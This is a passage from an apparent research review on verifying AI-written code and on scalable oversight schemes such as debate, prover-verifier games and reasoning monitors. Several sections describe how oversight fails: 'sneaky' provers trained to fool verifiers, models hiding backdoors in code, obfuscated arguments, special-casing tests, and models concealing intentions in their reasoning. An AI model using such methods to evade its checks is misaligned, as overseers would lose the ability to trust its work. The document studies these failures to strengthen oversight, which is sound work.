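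Ugare and Chandra compared free reasoning with a template that the model had to fill in. The template asks what each patch changes, then requires a trace of every test under both patches, and a counterexample if the results differ. On 170 pairs that the researchers had chosen to be difficult, the results were:

| | Free reasoning | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Correct when the patches differed | 78.6% | 82.9% |
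| Correct when the patches were equivalent | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Average number of steps | 10 | 28 |

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The model wrongly reported a difference in 22 percent of equivalent pairs without the template and 7 percent with it. The share of real differences it missed fell only from about 21 to 17 percent, although the model took nearly three times as many steps with the template. Missed differences are the more dangerous error for a verifier because they become false acceptances.

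A second test used 200 patches by another AI agent, half of them correct. The model compared each with the known correct patch. Its accuracy was 86 percent when it gave a single answer without exploring the repository, 87 percent when it explored without the template, and 93 percent when it explored with the template. Exploration therefore helped very little until the model had to document what it found. The remaining errors occurred when the model assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed the behaviour of an outside library from its function names, or noticed a real difference but dismissed it as irrelevant.

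Ugare and Chandra suggest that a model's judgments of patches could replace test runs as a training reward. But the model's 93 percent accuracy is less reassuring if most candidates are wrong. If it misjudges 7 percent of both right and wrong candidates, and one candidate in ten is right, only about 60 percent of the candidates it accepts are right. The model also had the correct patch to compare with, which a loop working on a new problem would not have.

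Finding a fault was much harder for the model than comparing two patches, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The model saw a failing test from a Java project, but no error message, and had to name the faulty places in the code. On 90 bugs, its first five guesses covered every faulty place 47.8 percent of the time. This result fits Leike's claim that finding a bug is the hard part. An AI reviewer doesn't remove this difficulty, since a model then has to find the bug.

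### Reviewers who know less than the author

Someone who can't write a sorting function can still confirm that [1,2] is the wrong answer for [2,2,1] by comparing the two lists. Thinking of that input takes more knowledge, because the reviewer has to know that a Python set discards repeats, or at least suspect that duplicates might cause trouble. Reviewers without the relevant expertise often don't know which questions to ask.

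The little evidence on how well weaker reviewers judge code by stronger authors is mixed. Rajan reported that a weaker model can harden a test suite against a stronger one. But Iyengar found that a strong model's mistakes get past test suites more often than a weaker model's, and a reviewer who reads the code probably has the same difficulty catching them.

Reviewers could also fall behind proposers over time. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is easiest to verify when everyone agrees on what a good answer is, checks take seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track the quality of the answers, and answers can be ranked. Writing code that passes tests comes close to meeting these conditions, but writing good review comments doesn't, since engineers disagree about them and one comment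 can take an hour to check. If Wei is right, training may improve proposers faster than reviewers. However, the law is a conjecture, and it matters less if one model does both jobs and gains in general ability help with both.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI does use one model for both. In June 2024 it introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. In a blog post with the same title as the talk, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) credit CriticGPT with shaping their methods but say that it was built for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. Its successor, part of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reasons at length, uses tools and reads the whole repository. It reviews every pull request at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day.

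The reviewer is meant to comment only when the comment is worth the reader's time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

$$p\,S - v - (1-p)\,F$$

where $p$ is the chance that the comment is right, $S$ is the cost it avoids if it is right, $v$ is the cost of the time someone spends checking it, and $F$ is the harm done if it is wrong. Suppose a real bug would cost 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with an 80 percent chance of being right is worth 48 − 10 − 4 = 34 minutes. At 20 percent it is worth 12 − 10 − 16, or minus 14, so the reviewer should keep quiet. The break-even point is 37.5 percent. A comment about a typo that would cost one minute is worth minus 9 even if it is certainly right.

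OpenAI preferred precision (the share of comments that are right) to recall (the share of real faults that get a comment) because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Users can change the balance by telling the reviewer how much to report, from only the most critical and certain problems to everything.

The reviewer's threshold for commenting affects what a clean review means, because the reviewer may have had a suspicion that didn't meet it. If 20 percent of changes have a serious fault and the reviewer comments on half of those, with no false alarms, then about 11 percent of the changes that pass without comment are still faulty.

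Access to the rest of the code also made a large difference. Most earlier attempts gave the model only the diff, perhaps with a few surrounding lines. Under those conditions, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training specifically for review improved the results further. Ugare and Chandra's model gained little from exploring, but it already had a correct patch to compare with, so it had less need to work out what the code was supposed to do.

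OpenAI also tested how much computing the reviewer needs. It may need less than the writer, because a few well-chosen checks can be enough to show that a change is wrong, while writing a correct one often requires a broad search. The researchers collected faults that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then gave GPT-5.1-Codex varying token budgets to find them again. The model caught a large share of the serious faults with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms.

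This supports the premise that finding a fault takes less effort than writing the right change, at least for faults of this kind. But a similar model had already found every fault in the test, so the experiment doesn't cover faults that such models tend to miss. When the researchers cut the budget, performance also fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

OpenAI trains its models to write code using a different check from the reviewer that people use. The training check should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms, and it can use extra information about the task. A reviewer for developers has to infer what they intended and must not waste their time. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one verifier for both purposes could fail at both, because a model trained to satisfy it might write overly cautious code that is harder to review.

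OpenAI's evidence that its reviewer works is encouraging but incomplete. Authors change their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80 percent of reactions to the comments are positive. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged changes later need a bug fix, but it gives no figures. The company is judging its own product, and the percentages cover only the comments the reviewer made, not the faults it missed.

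### Correlated errors

A second reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. In general, if each misses a share $m$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho \, m(1-m)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, both reviewers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 percent, of the faults. The second reviewer then catches only 40 percent of the faults that got past the first, instead of the 80 percent it would catch with $\rho = 0$. With $\rho = 1$ it catches none of them.

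More reviewers may not solve the problem. One way to get a correlation of 0.5 is for about 11 percent of faults to be invisible to every reviewer, while each reviewer independently misses 10 percent of the rest. Under that assumption, the share of faults that all the reviewers miss levels off almost at once:

| Reviewers | If misses are independent | If reviewers share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
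| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.1% |

An author and a reviewer can also share a mistaken belief. If the author believes that converting a list to a set before sorting it is harmless, a reviewer who believes the same will approve the code. Authors also tend to fix the mistakes they recognise before submitting code, so those that remain are mostly ones they don't recognise. A reviewer that misses 20 percent of faults in general could therefore miss a far larger share in code it wrote itself.

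Codex and its reviewer use the same underlying model, which Trębacz names as a risk. The two could share blind spots, and the model could also learn to write code that avoids its own objections. To check for this, OpenAI compares how the reviewer treats code from Codex and code from people. The reviewer comments on 36 percent of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46 percent of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53 percent of its comments on human-written pull requests.

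Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both groups of pull requests, but they acknowledge that the groups differ and that there is no clean way to measure this directly. The 7-point gap could mean that the reviewer's comments on Codex's code are slightly worse, or that people ask Codex for different kinds of work or care less about polishing its code.

The larger problem is that these figures don't include faults the reviewer misses because it shares the author's misconception. The reviewer makes no comment on such a fault, so the percentage of useful comments stays the same. The faster drop in performance on model-written code in the budget experiment is a more direct warning sign because it measures faults the reviewer failed to find, though it too has several possible explanations.

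A reviewer model from another company should help if the two models have learned different habits. How much it helps has to be measured, since models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text, and Iyengar's models tended to fail on the same mathematics problems. An operator can estimate how correlated the reviewers' misses are by giving both the same changes with known faults and counting how many faults each misses alone and how many both miss.

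The way a loop uses reviewers can also make their errors more correlated. Each reviewer should decide before seeing the others' verdicts, because those verdicts can sway it, as in *Don't Read the Log*. Different kinds of verifier probably have less correlated errors than two models that read the same diff. A property-based test that tries lists with repeats will catch the faulty function even if all the reviewers make the same mistake about sets.

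### Human review capacity

Human reviewers are the most obvious source of a different point of view, but their time is limited. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

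The company reached its goal after ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, and review had changed considerably:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
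| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Human reviewers did more work in total. The number of pull requests tripled, so although reviewers commented on only 21 percent of them, that was roughly 1.7 times as many as before. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment.

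Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, the silent approvals may never have caught much, or nobody may have found the faults yet. He and colleagues see the data as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss defects that didn't lead to a quick reversal or repair, and don't assess how easy the code will be to maintain.

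AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. They received about 9 percent more human comments but no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret the delay as changes waiting in a queue for reviewers. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit developers' spending on it, so the strain on review may be smaller elsewhere.

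### Risk-based routing at Meta

If people can't review every change, they should review the ones most likely to cause harm. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that makes this choice automatically. Reviewers at Meta were also falling behind. Changes per developer rose 51 percent in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the average human-submitted change roughly doubled in length. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

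A change written by an AI agent goes through these steps:

1. RADAR checks where the change came from. Each set of standing instructions for the agent, such as "remove dead code", has its own record. Over the past 60 days its changes must have caused no production incidents and few reversals.
2. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial regulation.
3. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Instructions with a strong record qualify if the change is among the safest 50 percent, and others only if it is among the safest 20 percent.
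4. A language model reads the change. It must place every part in a safe category, such as added tests or refactoring that doesn't alter behaviour, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk sends the change to a person.
5. The change enters the codebase after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

The default is stricter for changes by human developers. Only the safest 5 percent qualify, and humans still review many of those after they enter the codebase.

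RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and let 331,720 into the codebase. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. They also say it reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

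RADAR's low incident rate doesn't show that it reviews code better than people do, because it was given the safest changes. Meta's description of its risk model allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. The model might flag the riskiest 10 percent of changes and catch 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 percent of changes would then cause 40 percent of incidents, so on average they would be about 13 times less likely to cause one than the flagged changes, even before review. A fair test would randomly assign similar low-risk changes to RADAR or to people.

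Meta also raised the share of changes that could qualify from the safest 25 percent to the safest 50 percent. Adams and colleagues say safety remained stable, but they give one incident rate for the whole set of changes rather than separate rates before and after the increase, so readers can't check whether the wider limit was as safe as the narrower one.

The sorting function shows where such a system is vulnerable. Suppose an agent told to simplify code replaces `sorted(xs)` with `sorted(set(xs))`. The change is one line long, looks like routine refactoring, and may come from a source with a perfect record, so the risk model could easily rate it as safe. Catching the fault then depends on the language model noticing that the new code removes duplicates, and on any tests the change has to pass.

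Reviewing code also teaches developers how the rest of the system works, and they lose this when they stop reading it, even if the code is correct. Adams and colleagues think the trade-off is worthwhile for now because RADAR handles mostly routine changes, but they expect that this could change as it handles more. Trębacz worries that companies will produce so much code that nobody understands what it does, which would make later faults harder to notice.

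### Over-reliance on a clean review

An AI reviewer's approval can also weaken the human review that follows. OpenAI warns against treating a clean review as a guarantee, but according to Trębacz, people there have already begun to treat it as one. She doesn't consider the problem prominent so far. OpenAI tracks how often faults get through as an indirect measure of the problem.

A person who approves whatever the AI reviewer approves will miss the same faults. If each would miss 20 percent of faults alone, and their misses were independent, only 4 percent would get past both. If the person follows the AI's verdict, 20 percent get through, even though the record shows two approvals. The approvals without comment at the company that He and colleagues studied may come from people who followed the AI's verdict or from careful readers who found nothing to criticise, and we can't tell which from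 the data.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and track code that nobody reads any more. A company could also plant known faults in a few changes and count how many get past the AI reviewer, the human reviewer, and both, as long as it removes them before release. This would measure misses directly, unlike comment counts and reversals, but only for the kinds of fault it planted.

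## Comparison with debate and other oversight schemes

An AI reviewer usually loses nothing by approving a faulty change. Debate is an oversight scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. The system arguing against the change wins only if it convinces the judge that something is wrong, so it has more reason to look for faults.

Debate can work much like a proposer-verifier loop. In the example of the sorting function that drops duplicates, one system submits `return sorted(set(xs))` as correct, and the other offers the input [2,2,1] as a counterexample. The judge runs the function on this list, gets [1,2] instead of [1,2,2], and decides for the second system. A proposer-verifier loop amounts to a one-round debate of this kind if its verifier is an adversarial tester, which searches for an input that breaks the particular candidate it receives. An ordinary test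 suite is a weaker opponent because its author chose the inputs before seeing the code.

A single failing input shows that the code has a bug, but if the tester finds none for `return sorted(xs)`, the judge still has to trust the tester's search or ask for a proof that the code is correct.

### Claims that need more rounds

One round is enough if the judge can run the code and recognise a wrong result. But some programs take too long to run. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps. The first states what the computer's memory held halfway through, the second says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 splits they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, describes this method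 for simulations. The method works only if the program does the same thing every time it runs.

In other cases the judge can run the code but can't tell whether the result is right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a long pull request:

1. The reviewing system claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input.
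2. The coding system traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, a call to a library function, and claims that the library behaves differently.
4. The coding system cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the production servers run a different version of the library.

The judge only has to look up which version the servers run, without reading the rest of the pull request. A similar argument could arise over our sorting function. Its author might answer [2,2,1] by saying that the lists contain customer numbers, which never repeat. The reviewer might then point to a report that uses the function to sort exam marks.

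Judging even a single output can take many rounds. A program playing the board game Go is right to resign only if its opponent has a winning reply to every move it could make, then to every move it could make after that, and so on to the end of the game. Two strong systems can settle the question by playing on from that position, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

### What a limited judge can check

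Irving and colleagues describe the value of extra rounds with complexity theory, which classifies questions by the time or memory needed to answer them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The table applies their classification to questions about code. (The lists have a limited length, the programs have a time limit, and the Go game has a limited number of turns, since Rice's theorem rules out a general method without such limits.)

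| Statements the judge hears | Example | Form of the question $q$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does this function sort [2,2,1] correctly? | $H(q)$ | P |
| One | Does this function fail on some list? | $\exists x: H(q,x)$ | NP |
| Two | Is there a short program that sorts every list? | $\exists x \, \forall y: H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| A number that grows with the question | Was the Go program right to resign? | $\exists x_0 \, \forall x_1 \, \exists x_2 \ldots : H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

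NP contains the questions for which every "yes" answer has a written proof that the judge can check quickly. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. The two-statement formula has the same form as the 2006 sketching system's search for hole values that work on every input.

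The claim that a particular function has no bug belongs to the class coNP, in which every false claim has a short disproof. Nobody knows whether every true claim in coNP also has a short proof, so a judge who accepts only written proofs might be unable to confirm that a correct function is correct. If the opponent would certainly have found any bug, the judge can conclude that the function is correct when the opponent reports none.

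Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. The full case for resigning a game of Go includes every possible continuation, but the judge sees only one, in which each side makes its best moves. If either side plays badly, that continuation proves little about whether to resign.

The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy. Their hopes for real debates depend on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question. In their own small experiment, two systems argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and each could reveal a few pixels to a judge. With six pixels revealed in total, the judge was 88.9 percent accurate in debate, compared with 59.4 percent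 when the pixels were chosen at random.

### Interactive proofs

A weak judge can also learn from a stronger system without a second debater. In an interactive proof, the judge questions one untrusted prover and chooses some of the questions at random. Suppose the prover claims that two network diagrams are different, meaning that no renaming of the nodes would turn one into the other. The judge secretly picks one diagram at random, shuffles its labels, and asks which diagram it came from. A strong prover can always tell if the networks differ, but has to guess if they are the same, because the shuffled copy could have come from either. A prover making a false claim would answer 20 such questions correctly about once in a million attempts.

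Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, use code as their main example. A powerful AI writes programs by methods too obscure to trust, and a weaker, trusted AI questions it to find out whether a program meets its specification. A good protocol has two properties, which are soundness and completeness with a small allowance for error:

$$\text{right program, honest prover:} \;\; \Pr[\text{accept}] \geq 1 - \epsilon_c \qquad \text{wrong program, any prover:} \;\; \Pr[\text{reject}] \geq 1 - \epsilon_s$$

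In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a single prover can convince such a judge of any true answer in PSPACE, the same class that debate covers. If there are two provers who can't communicate during the questioning, the judge can compare their answers, and the class becomes larger. In the classical theory the two provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, so they could be copies of one model.

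Debate has an advantage over these methods when correctness depends on human judgement. Shamir's method rewrites a computation as algebra, which can't be done with a person's opinion about whether a list should keep its duplicates. Debate needs only the person's answer to the last disputed point. However, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover methods for computations that consult an outside source of answers, which could be a person, so a second debater may not always be necessary even in these cases.

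### Obfuscated arguments

An honest debater can lose because real debaters have limited computing power. Suppose a program tries every possible divisor of a very large number and raises an alarm if it finds one. A dishonest debater claims that the alarm will never go off. The number is the product of two large primes, and a quick mathematical test tells both debaters that it isn't prime, so both know the claim is false.

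The dishonest debater then splits the possible divisors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these ten claims is false. To find out which, it would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. It has to choose a range more or less at random, and it will probably choose one that contains no divisor and lose the debate.

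In the obfuscated arguments problem, a debater breaks a false claim into pieces so that nobody can locate the false piece. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem arose spontaneously in early debate experiments in 2020. A dispute about one run of a program is fairly safe from it, since both sides can rerun the program and find the step where their accounts differ. Claims about every possible input are more vulnerable, and they matter most for correctness.

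*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, avoids the problem by no longer splitting claims step by step. An honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the task requires, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is. A person checking a legal contract would read the same small number of sentences whatever its length. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also checked one of their main theorems in Lean.

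The drawback is that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge. For a pull request, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. Few programmers would consider that practical, and it gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that the two sides examine only what they disagree about.

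### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 protocol goes back to splitting claims but no longer requires the honest side to find the false piece. One system, the prover, defends a claim, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each piece is to be true:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be true together.
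3. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim until it is small enough for human judgement to settle.

In each round, the prover names the direction of the estimator's error. It gains in proportion to the size of the error if it is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong.

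Suppose the prover offers ten smaller claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator rates each claim 90 percent likely to be true, but it rates the whole argument false because one claim must be false. Whichever claim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the fault in the same way again, the error in the next round is about 1 point. The prover gains almost nothing by obfuscating because it can't point to a probability that is badly wrong.

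The guarantee has two halves. An honest estimator can hold its own, on average over the questions, against any dishonest prover, with computing power that is a bounded multiple of the prover's. An honest prover can win if it can answer all of its own smaller claims and if its argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the pieces cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each piece has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being different from what the prover says, then

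$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \leq \rho \, \varepsilon$$

for some modest number $\rho$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of all studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives $\rho = 4$.

Programs often fail this condition. If a program works only when all ten of its parts work, a 1 percent doubt about each part can add up to a 10 percent doubt about the program, so $\rho$ is 10, the highest possible value for ten parts. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is only $1/\rho^{d+1}$ when the debate splits the claim $d$ times. With $\rho = 10$ and three splits, that is one ten-thousandth. The estimator must be accurate enough to detect a reward this small, and the computing power it needs grows with the square of the accuracy. Here the theorem's bound on computing power is far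 higher than the computing power needed to check all 1,000 pieces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim a saving in computing power only for arguments in which $\rho$ is much smaller than the number of pieces.

They suggest that a coding system could make its case stable with many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one test would matter little. That may well work, but it would show only that the code probably behaves as intended, which is weaker than a proof. An honest prover with only unstable arguments loses, so the protocol, like a proof checker, gives up completeness to protect soundness.

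The theory is also still changing. An earlier version used a definition of stability that made the main theorem false. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision lists them as co-authors.

### Prover-verifier games

Debate trains the systems that argue but not the judge, while a prover-verifier game trains both. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil et al., 2021) introduced the idea. In its version, a prover sends one message and the verifier decides whether to accept it. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that a single message limits the method to problems in NP, and they propose versions with several rounds of questions.

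Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried the idea at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers. The prover was a large GPT-4-family model and the verifier a much smaller one. Each round of training had two phases:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct from incorrect solutions, using examples from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
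2. The prover learned to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds when it was much smaller than the prover. When it was a thousandth the prover's size (measured by the computing power used for the original training), new attackers could still fool it until the fourth round. When it was a hundredth the size, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

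Kirchner and colleagues mainly studied whether people could follow the solutions, giving human judges 45 seconds for each one. When training rewarded only correctness, the prover's solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the judges became slower and less accurate. After several rounds of the game, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as before training, and more of them were correct. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study had design flaws.

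The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to reduce it by having one model solve the problem and a second "translator" model turn the solution into something the verifier can check.

The same pressure probably exists for code, since a reward for passing tests doesn't depend on readability. Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a fast sorting routine that is hard to read. But their experiment used short arithmetic problems, and training required a known answer to each one. Hammond and Adam-Day add that a verifier trained to be right on average can still confidently accept some wrong programs. To be safe against a deliberate attack, it would have to do well in the worst case, which is much harder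 to train for.

### Early experiments with language models

Early debate experiments with language models used reading comprehension. The debaters could read a story that the judge could not see, so they could help simply by quoting it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer without an opponent:

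| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without access to the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Weaker language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

These results favour debate, but a code reviewer normally has the code. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with judges weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. According to Hammond and Adam-Day's summary of the results, debate had only a limited advantage over a judge who answered alone.

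*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) examines how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. It rates models on an Elo scale, as used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 9 percent. Against a system 400 points stronger in general ability, an overseer's estimated success rate is 51.7 percent in debate and 10 percent in Backdoor Code, a game in which one model hides a malicious change in a program and the other has to detect it.

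These two figures don't show that debate is five times as good. Each debate question had two possible answers, so 51.7 percent is barely better than guessing. The debates were also about general knowledge and reading, not code. In the code game, the ability to produce a working backdoor rose faster with general ability than the ability to detect one. Stronger models produced working backdoors more often, but these were no harder to detect than weaker models' working backdoors. The strongest model tested was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and the changes were simpler than real attacks, so the 10 percent figure is a rough guide at best.

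### Debate about code

The first attempt to test debate on code with human judges failed because the judges did unexpectedly well without debate. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots with models from 2024 and five judges who could not program. Each judge saw a function, an input and two possible outputs, and chose the output they thought was right. With debate, the judges were right in 8 of 10 cases in each pilot. With a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time, they were right in 10 of 10 and 9 of 10.

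The researchers did not count this as evidence against debate, because the models' arguments for wrong answers were too weak to mislead anyone. One argument was that a function counted "Hello world" as a sentence starting with "I" in a metaphorical sense. The sample was also tiny. This debate would never arise in a loop, because running the function shows which output is right.

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported a larger test with AI judges, on programming tasks and visual puzzles. Debaters chose their own positions instead of defending assigned ones. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in 4 and won in 1. Showing the judge only the proposed answers, without any arguments, worked as well or better in nearly every condition.

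In one set of coding debates, two GPT-5-mini models each proposed a program and a smaller model judged them. When both programs were wrong, the judge reached the right verdict 11 percent of the time after a debate and 62 percent after separate presentations. Seeing two confident systems answer each other's objections apparently made the judge think one of them must be right. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because a judge most needs to catch the cases in which every available answer is wrong.

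The debates did help find faults in the benchmark. When two systems disagreed, the cause was often an unclear task or a bad test. Elasky and Nakasako then found broken tests in 171 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks and ambiguous descriptions in 208. In a loop, a dispute between two AI systems could also be a reason to ask a person what the specification should say.

A second study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), had better results with a simpler format, in which one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The study used 976 competition programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. The table gives the change in the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score weighs correct and incorrect proposals equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

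| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, but in only one of the three on code. Where it helped, the share of incorrect answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its false rejections stayed about the same.

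Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the successful and unsuccessful pairings. In the successful ones, the critic was better at recognising wrong answers than the judge was alone, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the unsuccessful ones, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. This explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to treat it as a reliable rule.

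A single critique from an independent model helped the judge, but further rounds of debate made no measurable difference and rarely changed a verdict. The operator of a loop can therefore go to judgment after one critique, which takes much less compute than a full debate. If the critic's objection is a specific input, the loop can also run the program on that input instead of relying on the judge's reasoning.

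The result doesn't refute the theory that longer debates can settle harder questions. Competition problems are short and have precise specifications, so one counterexample is usually enough to show that a program is wrong. Disputes that need several rounds, like the one about the library version, rarely arise there. The study also tested debate only for labeling answers and didn't train any model on the labels. Training might produce better critics, but it might also produce more persuasive defenders of wrong code.

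### Five schemes compared

Task decomposition is often discussed alongside debate. In this scheme, a person or a weak AI splits a hard task into parts small enough to handle. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two versions. In "factored cognition", a person does the splitting, while "iterated distillation and amplification" automates it by training AI systems to imitate and extend the person's judgement. A reviewer could check a sorting program this way by examining the insertion step and the recursion separately.

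Another oversight scheme is to monitor a model's written reasoning. Current models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to write a special case for a test. This can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in the finished code. But training can make the reasoning unreadable, as it did with Kirchner and colleagues' prover, or teach a model to hide its intentions, as in the earlier work that Ghosh cites.

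| Scheme | What the judge checks | What the judge needs | What the scheme assumes of the AI systems | How it fails when the proposer is much stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer-verifier loop | One candidate against a specification | Tests, a proof checker or a capable reviewer | Nothing about the proposer if the verifier is sound; otherwise, that its mistakes are of kinds the verifier catches | The proposer finds wrong code that passes weak tests, or code that meets a faulty specification |
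| Debate | The point on which two systems disagree | Enough understanding to settle that point | The opponent is about as capable as the proposer and tries to win | The opponent can't locate the flaw, or the judge believes the more persuasive side |
| Prover-verifier game | A solution written to be easy to check | Training examples with known answers | The deceptive solutions in training resemble those the judge will meet later | The proposer finds a new kind of deceptive solution |
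| Task decomposition | Each part of the task | A way to split the task into parts it can judge | The systems that help with the parts answer honestly | The fault lies in how the parts combine, or nobody can split the task into simple parts |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | The reasoning behind the work | A readable record | The written reasoning reflects what really drives the model's actions | The model leaves the important reasoning out, or the monitor can't follow it |

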